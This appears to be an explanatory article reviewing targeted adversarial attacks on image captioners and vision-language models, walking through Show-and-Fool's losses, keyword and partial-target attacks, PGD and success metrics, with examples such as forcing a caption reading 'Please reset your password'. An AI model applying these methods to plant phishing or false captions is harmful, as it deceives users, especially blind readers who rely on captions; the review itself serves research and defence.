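# Targeted adversarial attacks on image captioning models

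## What does it mean to force a caption?

Image captioning models, or captioners, are neural networks that produce a sentence describing a picture. They learn from photographs paired with human descriptions, and people use them to search image collections and to describe pictures for web readers who cannot see them. An adversarial attack on a captioner is a small, deliberate change to the picture that makes the caption wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker first chooses the words the caption should contain, then searches for a change to the pixels that produces them. For example, an attacker can alter a photograph of horses in a field so that it still looks like one to a person, but the captioner produces "Please reset your password".

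### From pixels to words

Most captioners have an image encoder, which turns pixels into feature vectors (lists of numbers that summarise the picture's contents), and a decoder, which turns those vectors into a sentence one word at a time. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built what later attackers treated as the plain version of this design. Their encoder was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a type of network suited to images, and their decoder was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries a running memory from each word to the next. The decoder receives the image features once, followed by a special start word. It then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, adds one word to the sentence, and takes that word as its next input. It repeats these steps until it produces a special stop word.

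The probability of a whole caption y = y₁, …, yₙ for an image x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

A caption's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so it tends to shrink quickly as the caption gets longer. If each word of a ten-word caption has probability 0.9, the whole caption has probability of about 0.35. This is one reason to expect long target captions to be harder to force than short ones.

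The decoder gives each word a raw score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Word i gets exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zₖ) over the vocabulary, so a word whose logit is higher by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the Show-and-Fool attack, pointed out that the attacker only needs each target word to have the largest logit at its position, given the target words before it. The target sentence does not have to be probable in absolute terms. Meeting this condition guarantees the whole sentence under greedy decoding, where the captioner always takes the top word, but does not guarantee it under beam search, which keeps the k best partial sentences at every step (Vinyals and colleagues used 20).

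### What text a captioner receives

The only input to a CNN-RNN captioner besides the image is a start word, which is the same for every image.

Modern vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model in different ways. OpenFlamingo, an open-source version of the Flamingo model, has cross-attention layers that let the language model draw on the image features as it writes. LLaVA, another open model, has a simpler projection layer that maps the features into the space where the language model represents words. In both designs, the language model works by continuing text, so the operator has to write a prompt. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) uses the single word "Output:" for captioning and gives "A photo of" as another example.

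Prompts like these are the same for every image, so they carry no information about any particular one. Strictly speaking, a modern captioner computes p(y | x, z), where the prompt z is a constant. The statement "captioning has no text input" is literally true of older models, but for newer ones it means that no text bears on the content of the picture. A text query such as "What colour is the bus?" does bear on the content, because it implies that there is a bus and narrows the range of sensible answers. An attacker who controls only the pixels may have to work against it. Whether this makes the attack much harder is an empirical question, and the failure rate of captioners is the baseline for judging it.

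OpenFlamingo is an in-between case. An operator can give it a few example images with captions before the image of interest, and even its "zero-shot" mode includes captions for hypothetical images. The input then contains a good deal of text, but all of it is about other images.

### Who is harmed

An attacker can use a forced caption against an honest user. Schlarmann and Hein describe a user who gives a model an ordinary-looking image that a malicious third party has already altered. The user takes the caption for the model's own description and may believe a false news item in it or follow a link to a malicious website. This differs from jailbreaking a language model, where the user is the attacker and wants output that the model ought to refuse. Sometimes no person reads the forced caption. *CaptionFool* (2026) lists social media platforms and search engines among the automated systems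 that an attacker could mislead.

Blind readers are the worst placed to detect a forced caption, because the obvious check is to look at the picture. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), in a review of work on accessible tools, says blind and low-vision users cannot independently confirm whether AI descriptions are accurate. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier findings that these users trust AI captions on social media too much, and that they caught only about half of the errors when using object-detection tools. *CANVAS* (2026) cites research by MacLeod and colleagues on blind users' excessive trust in captions phrased with certainty. An attacker who controls the wording can make a false caption sound certain. But this research is about captioners' ordinary mistakes, and applying it to planted sentences is an inference.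 A reader might well find a password request under a holiday photograph odd, but would not be struck by a plausible false description.

### The budget

The honest-user setting limits how the attacker can alter the picture, since a visible change might reveal the attack. When the caption's reader is blind, the change is meant to escape the notice of other people who handle the image, such as a friend who forwards it. Attackers therefore need a way to measure the size of a change.

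A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to all these values, and there are two common measures of its size:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The first, ℓ2, measures the total change, so it permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to very many. The second, ℓ∞, measures only the largest change to any single value, and *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) prefers it because it is easy to understand. The budget ε is the maximum ℓ∞ allowed. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255.

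| Budget ε | Range open to a value that starts at 120 | Largest change, as a share of the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | 3.1% |
| 16/255 | 104 to 136 | 6.3% |

Schlarmann and Hein call perturbations at 1/255 and 4/255 hardly visible, especially at the smaller budget, and they class 16/255 as large.

Converting between the two measures depends on the number of values in the image and the scale they use. Changing each of m values by ε produces a change with an ℓ2 size of ε√m. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, so changing each by a single step gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Chen, Zhang and colleagues let pixel values run from −1 to 1, and on that scale the same visible change has twice the ℓ2 size.

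### Finding the perturbation

An attacker who holds the model's weights does not have to guess. The path from pixels to word probabilities is one long differentiable calculation, so the attacker can compute a gradient, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that makes the target sentence more likely. The quantity to reduce is usually the negative log-probability of the target ŷ:

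L(δ) = −Σₜ log p(ŷₜ | ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁, x + δ)

The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) describe in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* as arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack. It has three steps.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of L, and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers L. Only the sign of the gradient counts at this step; its size does not.
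3. Project. Any value that has strayed more than ε from where it began goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range for a pixel goes back inside it. Then return to step 2.

With ε = 4/255, a value that began at 120 and has crept up to 126 goes back to 124.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that strong attacks may need thousands of iterations to estimate a model's robustness accurately. So a low success rate after a short run may only mean that the search stopped too early.

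Show-and-Fool minimised c · loss + ‖δ‖₂² rather than setting a fixed distortion budget, with the constant c balancing attack success against distortion. Experiments of this kind measure how much distortion successful attacks needed, while PGD experiments measure how often attacks succeed within a given ε.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong caption, so the attacker raises the negative log-probability of the true one. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a caption and lowers its negative log-probability. This is much harder, because many captions are wrong for a given picture but only one is the target.

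Targets vary in how much of the caption they specify. A complete target is a whole sentence. A partial target fixes the words at certain positions, such as "dog" in second place, and leaves the others open; *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) studied this case. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) also changed the second word to "dog" but required every other word to stay the same, so its target was complete, though very close to the original caption. A keyword target is a set of words that may appear anywhere in the caption. Given "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the captioner can produce any sentence that contains them.

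The attacker's knowledge of the model varies as well, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts it into three levels.

- White-box attackers know the whole system. NIST's definition includes the training data, but for a gradient attack on a captioner the weights are enough, and anyone can download those of an open model.
- Grey-box attackers know a part. With captioners that part is often the image encoder. LLaVA, for example, uses an existing encoder called CLIP, so an attacker can study CLIP and leave the language model aside.
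- Black-box attackers can at most send images and read the captions that come back. They may search by trial and error, or they may attack a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope that the altered image also fools the victim. The term for an image that does so is transferable, as Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define it.

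NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. The reason for studying white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

### When does an attack count as a success?

A targeted attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model picks the attacker's label from a fixed list. Captions don't come from a fixed list, and many of them mean nearly the same thing. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images that meet the criterion for success, can therefore change a lot depending on the criterion.

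Chen, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a bathroom until the captioning model Show and Tell produced their target caption, "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard." When they gave the same altered image to a second model, Show-Attend-and-Tell, it produced "A man on a surfboard in the air." Whether the attack worked on the second model depends on how closely a caption must match the target to count as forced.

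Exact match requires the chosen words to appear as specified. For a complete target, the strictest version requires the output to be identical to the target. Schlarmann and Hein use a looser version, containment, which requires the full target string to occur somewhere in the output. The surfboard caption fails both versions, while "Please reset your password to continue" would pass only containment if the target were "Please reset your password".

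BLEU gives partial credit by computing what share of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) also occur in a reference, here the target, counting each n-gram at most as often as the reference contains it. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one to four words and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some papers. In the surfboard caption, five of eight words match, and the penalty for shortness, e^(1 − 10/8) ≈ 0.78, lowers BLEU-1 to 0.49. No run of three words matches, so BLEU-4 is zero. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, warn that BLEU performs poorly on single sentences. They found that even a human caption scores only 0.217 on BLEU-4 against five other people's captions of the same picture, so a low score between two captions is weak evidence that they disagree.

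| Test applied to "A man on a surfboard in the air" | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete target, identical | fail |
| Complete target, containment | fail |
| Partial target: second word "man" | pass |
| Keyword target: "man", "surfboard" | pass |
| Keyword target: "man", "wave" | fail |
| BLEU-1 against the target | 0.49 |
| BLEU-4 against the target | 0 |
| Semantic match | depends on the threshold or the question |

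Semantic match requires the output to mean roughly what the attacker wanted, according to a similarity measure or a second model that acts as judge. The judge would presumably pass the caption if it only had to be about a man with a surfboard, but might not if the man had to be riding a wave.

*CIDEr* (2014) introduced the CIDEr score, which is used mainly to evaluate untargeted attacks. It compares a caption with several human references and gives more weight to n-grams that are rare across the dataset, so "surfboard" counts for more than "on a". The more an untargeted attack lowers the score, the more successful it is. The score has a minimum of zero and no fixed maximum; the best captioner of 2023 scored about 155 on COCO, the usual test set. Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions at random among the images and got an average score of 3, so a score near 3 means that the captions match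 their images no better than chance.

CIDEr does not suit targeted attacks because of how it weights n-grams. The weight of an n-gram depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the total number of images to the number whose references contain it. If the attacker wants the same sentence from every image, that sentence is the reference for all of them. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the words the attacker is trying to force have zero weight.

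## How did the first attacks force a whole sentence?

Show-and-Fool was the first published method for making a captioner produce a chosen sentence word for word. Chen, Zhang and colleagues described it in December 2017 in a paper of the same name, which they believed to be the first work on adversarial examples for image captioning. They published the paper at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2018 as *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*.

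*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) made a similar claim about vision-language models in general, and its first version appeared three months earlier under another title. That version attacked only models that answer questions about pictures, so both claims can be true. A later version added an attack on a dense captioner, which writes a separate short caption for each region of a picture.

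### Why a caption is harder to force than a label

An attacker targeting an image classifier only has to make one chosen label score highest. Chen and colleagues saw two problems with treating each caption as a separate label. There could be more labels than training images, and many labels would mean the same thing, such as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" and "A brown teddy bear sitting on top of a bed." The recurrent decoder was another difficulty. Researchers had studied attacks on RNNs much less than attacks on CNNs, and the losses they used against classifiers assume a single output, whereas a captioner chooses each word based on the ones before it.

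With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word strings, but an attacker doesn't have to search through them because the probability of a caption is a product over its words. To force a ten-word sentence, the attacker has to make the target word the most probable of the 10,000 at each of the ten positions. The hard part is doing this at all ten positions with a single perturbation.

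### The objective

Show-and-Fool searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

where x is the original image and every value of x + δ must lie between −1 and 1, the valid range for pixels on this scale. The loss falls as the model gets closer to producing the target, and the second term falls as the altered picture gets closer to the original. The constant c sets the balance between them. Chen and colleagues modelled this objective on Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers.

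An optimiser left to itself can push pixel values out of the valid range. PGD handles this by clipping the values after every step. Chen and colleagues instead changed the variable, so that invalid values cannot arise:

x + δ = tanh(w + a), where a = arctanh(x)

The optimiser adjusts w, which can be any number. Tanh turns every number into one between −1 and 1, so the result is always a valid pixel. When w = 0, the result is the original image.

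A bright pixel with a value of 250 out of 255 is 0.961 on the −1 to 1 scale, so a is 1.956. Setting w to 1 raises the pixel to 254.3, and setting w to 5 raises it to 254.9998, but no value of w takes it past 255. A small change in w moves very bright and very dark pixels less than mid-grey ones, and it moves this pixel only about 8% as far as a mid-grey one.

### The search for c

A larger c makes success more likely but permits more distortion, and the right value differs from image to image. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for c on each image, in five rounds. They began with c = 1 and multiplied it by ten after each failure. After a success, they tried the midpoint between a failed value and a successful one, to approach the smallest c that works.

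For example, if the attack fails at 1 and succeeds at 10, the third round uses 5.5. If 5.5 succeeds, the fourth uses 3.25, and if 3.25 fails, the fifth uses 4.375. Each round has 1,000 optimisation steps, which took about 38 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so five rounds take a little over three minutes per image.

### Two losses for a complete target

The first loss is the negative log-probability of the target sentence ŷ. Write zₜ(k) for the logit of word k at position t. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

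log p(ŷ | x + δ) = Σₜ [ zₜ(ŷₜ) − log Σₖ exp zₜ(k) ]

The first term in the bracket is the target word's logit, and the second is a normaliser that covers the whole vocabulary. The normaliser is the same for every candidate word that could follow the same earlier words.

Chen and colleagues treat the normaliser as a constant and drop it. Strictly, it is constant only within a single position, because it varies with the image and the preceding words. Without it, one can still tell whether a target word is the most likely at its position, but not whether the target sentence is more likely than every other sentence.

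This leads to the second loss, which compares each target word with its strongest rival:

loss = Σₜ max{ −ε, maxₖ≠ŷₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(ŷₜ) }

Here ε is a confidence margin measured in logits, not the pixel budget it stands for elsewhere. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments, so the loss for a target word stops falling once that word is about 2.7 times as probable as the most probable alternative.

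The table shows an example for one word whose highest-scoring alternative has a logit of 3.0. For comparison, the last column gives that word's negative log-probability, assuming the vocabulary contained only these two words.

| Target word's logit | Rival minus target | Margin loss (ε = 1) | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.95 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| 4.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.20 |

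When the target word's logit is 1.2, it is below the rival's, and the optimiser can lower the loss by raising the target's logit or lowering the rival's. At 3.5 the target word ranks first, but by less than the margin, so the optimiser can still lower the loss by widening the gap. At 4.5 the term has reached its floor of −1 and no longer contributes to the gradient, so the updates can go towards the words that still trail their rivals. The negative log-probability has no floor, so it keeps falling as the logit of a word that already ranks first rises.

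Another small difference is that the log-probability sum includes the special stop word that ends the caption. The margin sum, as printed, ends at the last ordinary word, so it doesn't directly reward the captioner for stopping there.

Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing captioners in general, because some defences weaken the gradients that pass through the softmax. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network so that its probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The derivative of the margin loss with respect to the target word's logit stays at −1 until that logit exceeds every other by the required margin.

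The argument is weaker against the log-probability loss than it appears. If p is the target word's probability, the derivative of −log p with respect to that word's logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 when the word is very improbable. In exact arithmetic, the gradient vanishes only as p approaches 1. A program can still fail if it rounds a tiny probability down to zero before taking the logarithm.

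### Why the decoder receives the target's own words

Both losses are computed from the logits at every position, which depend on the words the decoder has received so far. Chen and colleagues feed the decoder the target sentence, even if the captioner would currently produce a different one.

In one example, the captioner originally describes a photograph of a stop sign as "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road." The target caption is "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." To find out whether "bear" can score highest as the fourth word, the attacker needs the logits that follow "A brown teddy". The logits that follow "A red stop" would mostly show that "sign" is a likely next word.

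Greedy decoding reproduces the sentence when each target word scores highest at its position, given the target words before it. Feeding in the target words also keeps the calculation differentiable, because the attack avoids picking the top word at each step, a discrete choice with no useful gradient. Developers train captioners in much the same way, feeding in the earlier words of a human caption, which is called teacher forcing.

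The attack feeds the target caption's words to the decoder only during the search. To test the altered image, Chen and colleagues ran the captioner normally, so it used its own previous words as input. One wrong word can then spoil the rest of the sentence, because the decoder continues from a beginning that the loss never covered.

### What the test found

Chen and colleagues attacked a pretrained version of Show and Tell that used a CNN called Inception-v3 as its image encoder. Better captioning models already existed, but the researchers expected others with the same CNN-RNN design to be about as vulnerable. They drew 1,000 images at random from the COCO validation set and ran the attack with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each variable.

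With the margin loss, the captioner's top caption was identical to the target for 95.8% of the images, and the successful images had a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.213. With the log-probability loss, the figures were 95.4% and 1.858. The gap of 0.4 percentage points in success rate is well within chance for 1,000 images. The lower distortion is a point in favour of the simpler log-probability loss, at least against a captioner with no defence.

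A distortion of 2.213 is very small. Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. Spread evenly, this distortion would change each value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack spreads it unevenly, so some pixels may change much more. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the picture would round away part of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the model still produces the forced caption after this rounding.

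The 2017 version also includes an untargeted attack, which gives a rough idea of how much extra distortion it takes to force a specific sentence. With c fixed at 1, the untargeted attack produced captions that scored only 0.100 on BLEU-4 against the model's original top five, at a mean distortion of 1.679. Forcing a specific sentence took about a third more distortion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the untargeted attack did not search for c or have a criterion for success, but forcing a specific sentence does not seem to have required vastly more distortion.

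For the altered stop sign, the captioner's second and third choices were "A brown teddy bear sitting on top of a bed" and "A large brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The loss rewarded only the exact target sentence, but close paraphrases also became likely. The perturbation probably gave the image features like those of a teddy bear photograph, which the decoder then described in its usual way. In another example, Chen and colleagues changed the caption of an elephant image to "A black and white photo of a group of people". The third choice was "A black and white photo of a black and white horse", so the runners-up do not always keep the target's meaning.

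### How close the failures came

The margin loss failed on 4.2% of the images. For these images, Chen and colleagues compared the captioner's top five captions with the target caption at each value of c. Their table also covers the 4.6% of images on which the log-probability loss failed.

| c | Margin loss: ℓ2 distortion | Margin loss: BLEU-4 | Log-probability loss: ℓ2 distortion | Log-probability loss: BLEU-4 |
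|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.726 | 0.252 | 1.503 | 0.354 |
| 10 | 3.400 | 0.415 | 2.637 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 7.690 | 0.361 | 5.085 | 0.485 |
| 1,000 | 16.033 | 0.402 | 11.15 | 0.542 |
| 10,000 | 23.305 | 0.417 | 19.69 | 0.531 |

These are high scores for captions that count as failures. When Chen and colleagues gave the same unaltered photographs to Show and Tell and to a second captioner, the two models' captions scored 0.352 against each other. The failed attacks mostly came at least that close to their targets, although the comparison is loose because the failures are scored on five captions each. A semantic criterion would probably have counted some of them as successes, but how many is unknown because the paper reports averages, which could combine a few very close captions with some that are far off.

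Allowing more distortion did little for the images on which the attack failed. When c rose from 10 to 10,000, distortion under the margin loss grew almost sevenfold, but BLEU-4 only went from 0.415 to 0.417. The failures were therefore probably not due to allowing too little distortion. The optimiser may have got stuck, or some target captions may be hard to reach from some photographs. Restarting from random points might distinguish these explanations, but the procedure did not include restarts.

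### Where the target sentences came from

Every target in this experiment was a caption that Show and Tell had generated for another randomly chosen validation image. Chen and colleagues argue that a captioner can only produce the kinds of sentence it learned in training. If the training captions contain no negative statements, for example, the model is very unlikely to generate one, so they regard such targets as infeasible. They compare their choice of targets to the common practice in classifier research of leaving out images the classifier already gets wrong, so that the test measures only the effect of the attack.

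This is reasonable for a first test, but it makes the 95.8% result narrower than it sounds. The captioner already produces each target sentence, word for word, for at least one natural photograph. Show and Tell's decoder receives the picture only as a single set of features, so features that yield the target exist. The experiment shows that a tiny change to one photograph can usually bring its features close enough to such features to produce the target, but not that the decoder can produce a sentence it would never produce for a natural photograph.

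If the target caption is "Please reset your password" and "password" is missing from the captioner's vocabulary, the word has no logit and no perturbation can produce it. If all the words are in the vocabulary but never occur together in training captions, the attack might still work, but less easily or on fewer images. The complete-caption experiment includes neither kind of target. It also leaves out negations and ordinary human captions, which the model is less likely to generate than its own captions.

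Xu and colleagues' attacks on question-answering models succeeded on about 98% of common question-answer pairs and 90 to 94% of rare ones, which is some evidence that unusual targets are harder. But even the rare pairs came from the dataset the models were built for, so they are a milder test than a phishing message would be.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an attack could produce a false but ordinary description, such as a teddy bear in place of a stop sign, so their results bear more directly on that kind of harm. They give no success rate for planting instructions or links in a caption.

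## Can the attacker choose single words or their positions?

An attacker can target a single word, such as "dog", without choosing the rest of the caption. Chen and colleagues built a keyword version of Show-and-Fool for this and tested it with one to three keywords. They thought that leaving the rest of the caption open might make the attack easier, but they also expected a harder search because there is no specific target sentence.

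### Keywords anywhere in the caption

The margin loss for a complete caption measures how far each target word trails its strongest rival at its own position. A keyword has no position of its own, so the keyword loss computes this margin at every position and keeps the smallest:

loss = Σⱼ minₜ max{ −ε, maxₖ≠Kⱼ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

Here Kⱼ is the j-th keyword, and ε is again the confidence margin of 1, not the pixel budget. Because the loss takes the minimum over positions, the optimiser works on the position where the keyword is closest to being the highest-scoring word.

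The logits at each position depend on the words before it, but this version has no target sentence to feed to the decoder. Chen and colleagues start by feeding it the caption of the unaltered picture. After every five optimisation steps, they run the captioner on the altered picture and feed in the new caption. Suppose the caption begins "A cake that is sitting" and "dog" overtakes "cake" as the second word. Until the next update, the logits for the third word are still computed from "A cake", so they are wrong for the caption the model would now write.

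With two or more keywords, the attack can get stuck when two of them score well at the same position, because only one can occupy it. Suppose the keywords are "dog" and "cat", the current caption is "A dog playing with a ball", and only two positions matter.

| Position | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "cat" | Best other word | Margin for "dog" | Margin for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, now "dog" | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
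| 6, now "ball" | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Each keyword has its smallest margin at position 2, so the loss is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. Raising the score of "cat" there lowers one term and raises the other by the same amount, so the two gradients cancel while the lead is smaller than 1. Only the distortion penalty then changes the picture, moving it back towards the original.

Chen and colleagues added a gate to prevent this. If one keyword already ranks first at a position, the gate replaces every other keyword's margin there with a very large number. "Cat" then has its smallest margin at position 6, and the loss becomes −0.2 + 3.0 = 2.8. The optimiser can now lower the loss by raising "cat" above "ball", which would give the caption "A dog playing with a cat".

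Another version of the attack uses log probabilities and takes each keyword's highest probability at any position. Its gate sets a keyword's probability to zero at any position where another keyword is already the most probable word. Both versions ran on 1,000 images, and an attack counted as successful only if the caption contained all the keywords.

| Target | Margin loss: success | Margin loss: ℓ2 distortion | Log-probability loss: success | Log-probability loss: ℓ2 distortion |
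|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |

Forcing a single keyword into the caption took little distortion, but forcing two or three took more on average than forcing a whole sentence. The extra distortion probably comes from searching without a known sentence. The keyword target can't be harder to satisfy, because Chen and colleagues took the keywords from a caption that Show and Tell had produced for another photograph, and forcing that entire caption would also produce the keywords.

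The keywords for each image all came from one caption, so they were also words that fit together. For a photograph of a giraffe the keywords were "soccer", "group" and "playing", and for a bus they were "tub", "bathroom" and "sink". The success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack works with words that rarely share a caption, such as "giraffe" and "sink".

Most of the failures with three keywords were near misses. At the highest value of c, every failed caption under the margin loss contained at least one of the three keywords, and the average was 1.59.

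### Words at fixed positions

An attacker who chooses only keywords can't specify who does what, because "A dog chasing a cat" and "A cat chasing a dog" contain the same words. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, by Yan Xu, Baoyuan Wu and colleagues, studies targets that do specify this. (This is not the Xu group that attacked question-answering models.) One of its partial targets is "A man ___ a horse in a field", where the captioner is free to fill the blank.

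The probability of a partial target is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that fit it. With two free words and a vocabulary of 10,000, 100 million sentences fit, too many to add up at every step. Xu, Wu and colleagues treat the free words as latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes, and offer two ways to avoid the full sum.

One is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the free words and changing the picture.

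1. Hold the picture still and go through the free positions from left to right. Give every word in the vocabulary a probability at each one, based on the words before it. Where an earlier word is itself free, average the log-probabilities over its likely values.
2. Keep only the three most probable words at each free position. Three free words then leave 27 sentences to consider.
3. Hold these probabilities still and change the picture to maximise Σ q(h) log p(fixed words, h | x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂², where h is one way of filling the blanks and q(h) is its probability from the earlier steps.
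4. Return to step 1, for at most 50 rounds.

For the horse example, step 1 might give "riding" a probability of 0.7, "with" 0.2 and "on" 0.1. Step 3 then gives most weight to "A man riding a horse in a field" and a little to the other two sentences. A larger value of the constant λ penalises distortion more, which is the opposite of how Show-and-Fool's c works.

The alternative is a structural support vector machine (SVM), a method that pushes the right answer above the wrong ones by a margin. The attack fills the blanks with a single best guess. It then looks for the strongest rival caption, and while it does so it adds a bonus of 1 to the log-probability of any wrong word at a fixed position. Finally it changes the picture to reduce

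λ‖δ‖₂² + log p(rival) − log p(target with its blanks filled)

and looks for a new rival.

The bonus makes the attack continue after the right word has become the most probable. If the right word has probability 0.5 and a wrong one 0.3, their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.20. The bonus raises the wrong word's value to −0.20, so it still counts as the rival. The wrong word stops counting once the right word is about 2.7 times as probable.

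### Why free words made the attack fail more often

Xu, Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with five targets each. As in the Show-and-Fool experiment, every complete target was a caption that the attacked model had produced for another photograph. They made the partial targets by blanking out words in these captions, always keeping the opening "a". An attack succeeded only if every fixed word appeared at its position. The table shows the success rates for Show-Attend-and-Tell, whose decoder uses the image features again before each word, and for Show and Tell, whose decoder receives them only at the start.

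| Target | Show-Attend-and-Tell, EM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, SVM | Show and Tell, EM | Show and Tell, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.26% | 98.06% | 44.04% | 49.24% |
| One free word | 91.54% | 91.26% | 50.34% | 58.08% |
| Two free words | 75.90% | 84.66% | 40.94% | 46.34% |
| Three free words | 56.04% | 75.26% | 34.08% | 39.78% |
| One fixed word | 89.08% | 85.00% | 46.06% | 28.70% |
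| Two fixed words | 86.20% | 73.10% | 42.48% | 21.18% |
| Three fixed words | 89.20% | 70.80% | 49.62% | 22.70% |

On Show-Attend-and-Tell, leaving three words of the target caption free cut the EM attack's success rate from 99.26% to 56.04%. Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty about which words the captioner will generate in the free positions, since those words affect the fixed words that follow.

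One of the failures in Xu, Wu and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* for the paper shows how this happens. The target was "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer". The captioner filled the second blank with "soccer", since "playing soccer" is a common phrase. "Game of soccer" rarely follows "playing soccer", so the caption continued with "in a field" instead of the last three fixed words.

The formulas in the paper suggest why neither method prevents such failures. Both fill a blank based only on the words before it, regardless of whether the guess leads naturally to the fixed words after it. For example, "soccer" is a good guess after "playing" but a bad one before "game of soccer". The SVM targets one completion at a time, whereas EM targets as many as 27 at once, which may be why the SVM did better with two or three blanks.

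These lower rates measure the search methods more than the captioner's resistance, because any picture that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial target made from it. An attacker who needed only the fixed words could fill in the blanks with ordinary words and run the complete-caption attack, which worked 99.26% of the time. On Show and Tell, both methods even succeeded more often with a single free word than with the complete caption.

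Exact match also misjudges some results, both failures and successes. With "A baby is laying on a bed with a laptop" as the target, one failed attack produced the same sentence with "and a cord" at the end. Schlarmann and Hein's containment test would have counted this as a success. Another attack, which counted as successful, put the word "riding" where its partial target required, but the caption was "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom." A reader would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

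### Why Show and Tell resisted more

EM forced the complete caption in 99.26% of attempts on Show-Attend-and-Tell but in only 44.04% on Show and Tell. It reached 99.20% on a third captioner, self-critical sequence training (SCST), whose decoder, like Show-Attend-and-Tell's, receives image features at every word.

Xu, Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the path the gradient takes from each word to the image. In Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, each word has a direct connection to the image. In Show and Tell, the gradient from the tenth word passes back through all the earlier decoder steps before it reaches the pixels, and each step rescales it. If every step passed on 80% of the gradient, the tenth word would have about 13% of the first word's influence on the perturbation. Later words should therefore be harder to force, and success on Show and Tell did decline over the first seven positions,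 both for complete captions and for targets with one fixed word.

The models also used different image encoders, which alone could have caused the gap. Show and Tell used Inception-v3, and the other two used ResNet-101. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this by giving Show and Tell a ResNet-101 encoder. EM's success rate at forcing complete captions then fell from 44.04% to 34.28%. The encoder therefore matters, but swapping it widened the gap, so the decoder is the more likely cause.

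The perturbations also differed between models, covering the whole image on Show and Tell but concentrating in particular areas on the other two. In the two examples that the supplement examines, these were mostly the areas the captioner attended to as it produced each word. If a captioner attends to the image again before each word, the attacker may be able to insert separate words through different parts of the image, whereas Show and Tell generates the entire sentence from one set of features.

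The decline over positions is weaker evidence for the gradient explanation than it seems, because success would probably fall along the caption even if the gradients stayed strong. In a complete caption, an early mistake changes the decoder's input and can make every later word wrong. With one fixed word, a later position has more free words before it, and each of them can turn the sentence away from the target. Comparing the same positions in Show-Attend-and-Tell would help separate the causes, but the paper reports results by position only for Show and Tell.

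This also conflicts sharply with the earlier result from Chen and colleagues, who made Show and Tell, with the same Inception-v3 encoder, produce the complete target caption in 95.8% of attempts. A decoder that sees the image only once may make the attack harder, but it does not prevent it.

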